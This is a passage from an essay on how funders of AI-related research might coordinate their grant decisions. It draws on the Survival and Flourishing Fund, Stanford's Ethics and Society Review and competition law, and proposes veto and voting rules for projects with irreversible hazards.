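Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), a recommender in 2021 and 2024, describes the process in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*. In 2024 he had well over 100 charities to assess and decided where about $1 million went. For most charities, he read the application once and looked at a few of the linked documents. He seldom spent more than an hour on the phone even with those he investigated.

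With so little time, Zvi Mowshowitz felt most confident when someone he trusted was running or vouching for a project, or when he could verify an impressive achievement himself. He admits that this favours insiders over outsiders and says he tried to correct for it, but probably not enough. In the earlier *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, he worried more broadly that effective altruism was becoming an "inherently political and insider-biased system".

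Mowshowitz had also warned after 2021 that the process rewarded applicants for asking for large sums and telling a tidy story that linked them to credible people and involved no apparent risk. In 2024 he saw many applications that did this. By then, a change to the rating system let recommenders value the first $100,000 highly and the rest at little or nothing. The change made inflated requests less effective, but it can't do much about applicants who have learned to leave out the dangers.

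His main complaint about risk, however, is that funders still back too few strange, long-shot ideas, such as abstract mathematics that might prove very important. The system's reliance on a single champion is meant to help such ideas get funded. But under such time pressure, a recommender may recognise a brilliant idea and still miss a danger that would take a specialist a week to find.

The process doesn't bind Tallinn. In 2023 he gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the recommenders finished, and they suggested only $223,000. That year the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also coordinated with Lightspeed Grants, which had separate recommenders and many of the same applicants. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took them into account so that no applicant got too much. Coordinating was easier than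 usual because Tallinn was the largest funder of both.

### Reviewing AI proposals before paying

Reviewers can suggest a safer version of a project, whereas a vote can only accept or reject it. Large public funders already do something like this. In the European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme, applicants filled in an ethics checklist, and every proposal shortlisted for funding went through an ethics review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how at least two outside experts screened proposals and could send serious or complicated cases for a deeper assessment.

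Stanford University created a review specifically for AI. University ethics boards usually protect research participants, and under US rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. A board might therefore check that volunteers had consented to a study without considering how the finished software could affect everyone else.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, report on the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers applying to a large AI funding programme had to describe their project's risks to society and explain how their design would reduce them. After the programme had chosen proposals on merit, at least two academics from different fields read each one, and the researchers could not get their money until the review was finished. The programme kept the final decision.

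The panel reviewed 41 proposals and requested further responses on all six large ones and ten of the 35 small ones. It eventually supported every proposal. In a survey with answers from 23 of the 35 small projects, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again.

These results are encouraging about cooperation but weak evidence about safety. The survey came after the review, so nobody knows how careful the researchers would have been without it. Twelve of the project teams didn't answer, and a few of the researchers interviewed had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The panel rejected no projects in its first year, so it is unclear whether it would stop one that the researchers refused to change.

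The panel asked one team whether schools might use its AI tutors to replace teachers, and the team promised to design them for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team wanted to improve AI analysis of satellite images for environmental work. It recognised that authoritarian governments might use the same models for surveillance, but argued that those governments already had better data. The panel was not fully convinced and offered suggestions, but it approved the project without requiring a reply.

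Of these projects, the satellite project is most like the virology model, and it shows a limit of advice. A promise to use a model only for good purposes doesn't restrain anyone who downloads it. A reviewer would need to ask the virology engineers for something the funder could enforce, such as keeping the model on their own servers and receiving the money in stages.

Such a review takes time and expert attention. It also needs a funder willing to hold back money, which Bernstein and colleagues consider the scheme's most important feature. They found that the academics tended to act like referees grading a paper, although they were supposed to coach. In *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022), the Stanford centre that helps run the review offers it as a starting point for other organisations. Several small AI funders could share one panel, which would be cheaper than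 each building its own, but any mistake the panel made would affect them all.

### Competition law

Investors who agree with each other to refuse a company take a legal risk that an investor who refuses alone does not. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals about whom they deal with. If several venture firms promised each other not to back a start-up that automates office work, the start-up could accuse them of a boycott. Good intentions might not be a defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

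Charities have more freedom to coordinate, but competition law can apply to them too. In 1991 the US Justice Department sued the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the eight Ivy League universities, which had been meeting to agree how much financial aid to offer students admitted by more than one of them. The universities argued that this kept aid for the students who needed it most. The Ivy League universities settled, but MIT fought the case. In 1993 an appeals court held that competition law applied but that the trial judge should have considered the agreement's social benefits more fully. MIT then settled as well.

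Foundations probably face less legal risk if they share facts about a project and then decide separately whether to fund it than if they vote on whether anyone may fund it. The difference is larger for commercial investors. Each investor can publish its own policy against financing certain projects, but stopping rivals from financing them should be left to governments.

### Which rule for which project

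The right amount of coordination depends on how much damage a mistake could do and whether anybody could reverse it.

| Project | Suggested rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research, training or conferences | Each funder chooses freely, with a quick check for misconduct on larger grants |
| A risky tool on the developer's own servers | Each funder chooses freely, but pays in stages and can stop |
| A cheaper AI training method | A second opinion from someone who disagrees about acceleration, with no veto |
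| A dangerous model or dataset for public download | Consultation after any safety refusal, expert review and a limited veto |
| A stake in an AI company | Separate decisions by investors, with public rules for serious dangers |

Letting each funder decide independently works for ordinary grants because most failures only waste money, and good proposals may well outnumber harmful ones by more than 150 to one. One grantmaker suggested in 2023 that funders check with each other only on grants above about $50,000, since consultation can take more time than a small grant is worth. That threshold is sensible for spotting misconduct, but a grant's size is a poor guide to how dangerous the project is. Someone can post a hazardous dataset for a few thousand dollars, so the type of project should trigger a safety check, whatever it costs.

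Coordinating on whether to fund a cheaper training method is harder, because funders who disagree about it often want different futures. Giving each funder a veto would let whoever most fears faster AI decide for everybody. Getting a second opinion at least makes a funder who favors the project hear the best case against it.

For irreversible hazards, the number of funders affects which rule works. Requiring two yeses works well with five funders, but with fifteen, a project worth −1 would still get two yeses 71% of the time. Letting any funder veto a project they estimate at below −2 would cut that to 7%, and 98% of projects worth +1 would still go ahead. To keep the veto from being used routinely, the funders could limit it to a short list of hazards, require written reasons within two weeks, let the applicant reply, and allow a large majority to overrule it.

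Under that system, before paying, the fifteenth foundation would have had to speak to some of the fourteen that refused to fund the virology model. It might still have thought them too fearful, but it would have heard their reasons, and one of the fourteen would probably have vetoed the public release. The engineers could then have come back with the hosted version.

Funders who don't take part would weaken all of these measures. If one of the fifteen ignores the agreement, a project worth −1 has at least a 15.9% chance of being funded, however strict the others are. If five ignore it, the chance is at least 58%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which five countries can each alter the climate and one wants to vote on whether to do so but intends to go ahead whatever the result. They see a case for leaving that country out of the vote, since it isn't making the sacrifice the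 others are. Perhaps a donor who won't accept other funders' vetoes shouldn't be able to veto their projects. The other funders should still send that donor their warnings, because it is the most likely to need them.
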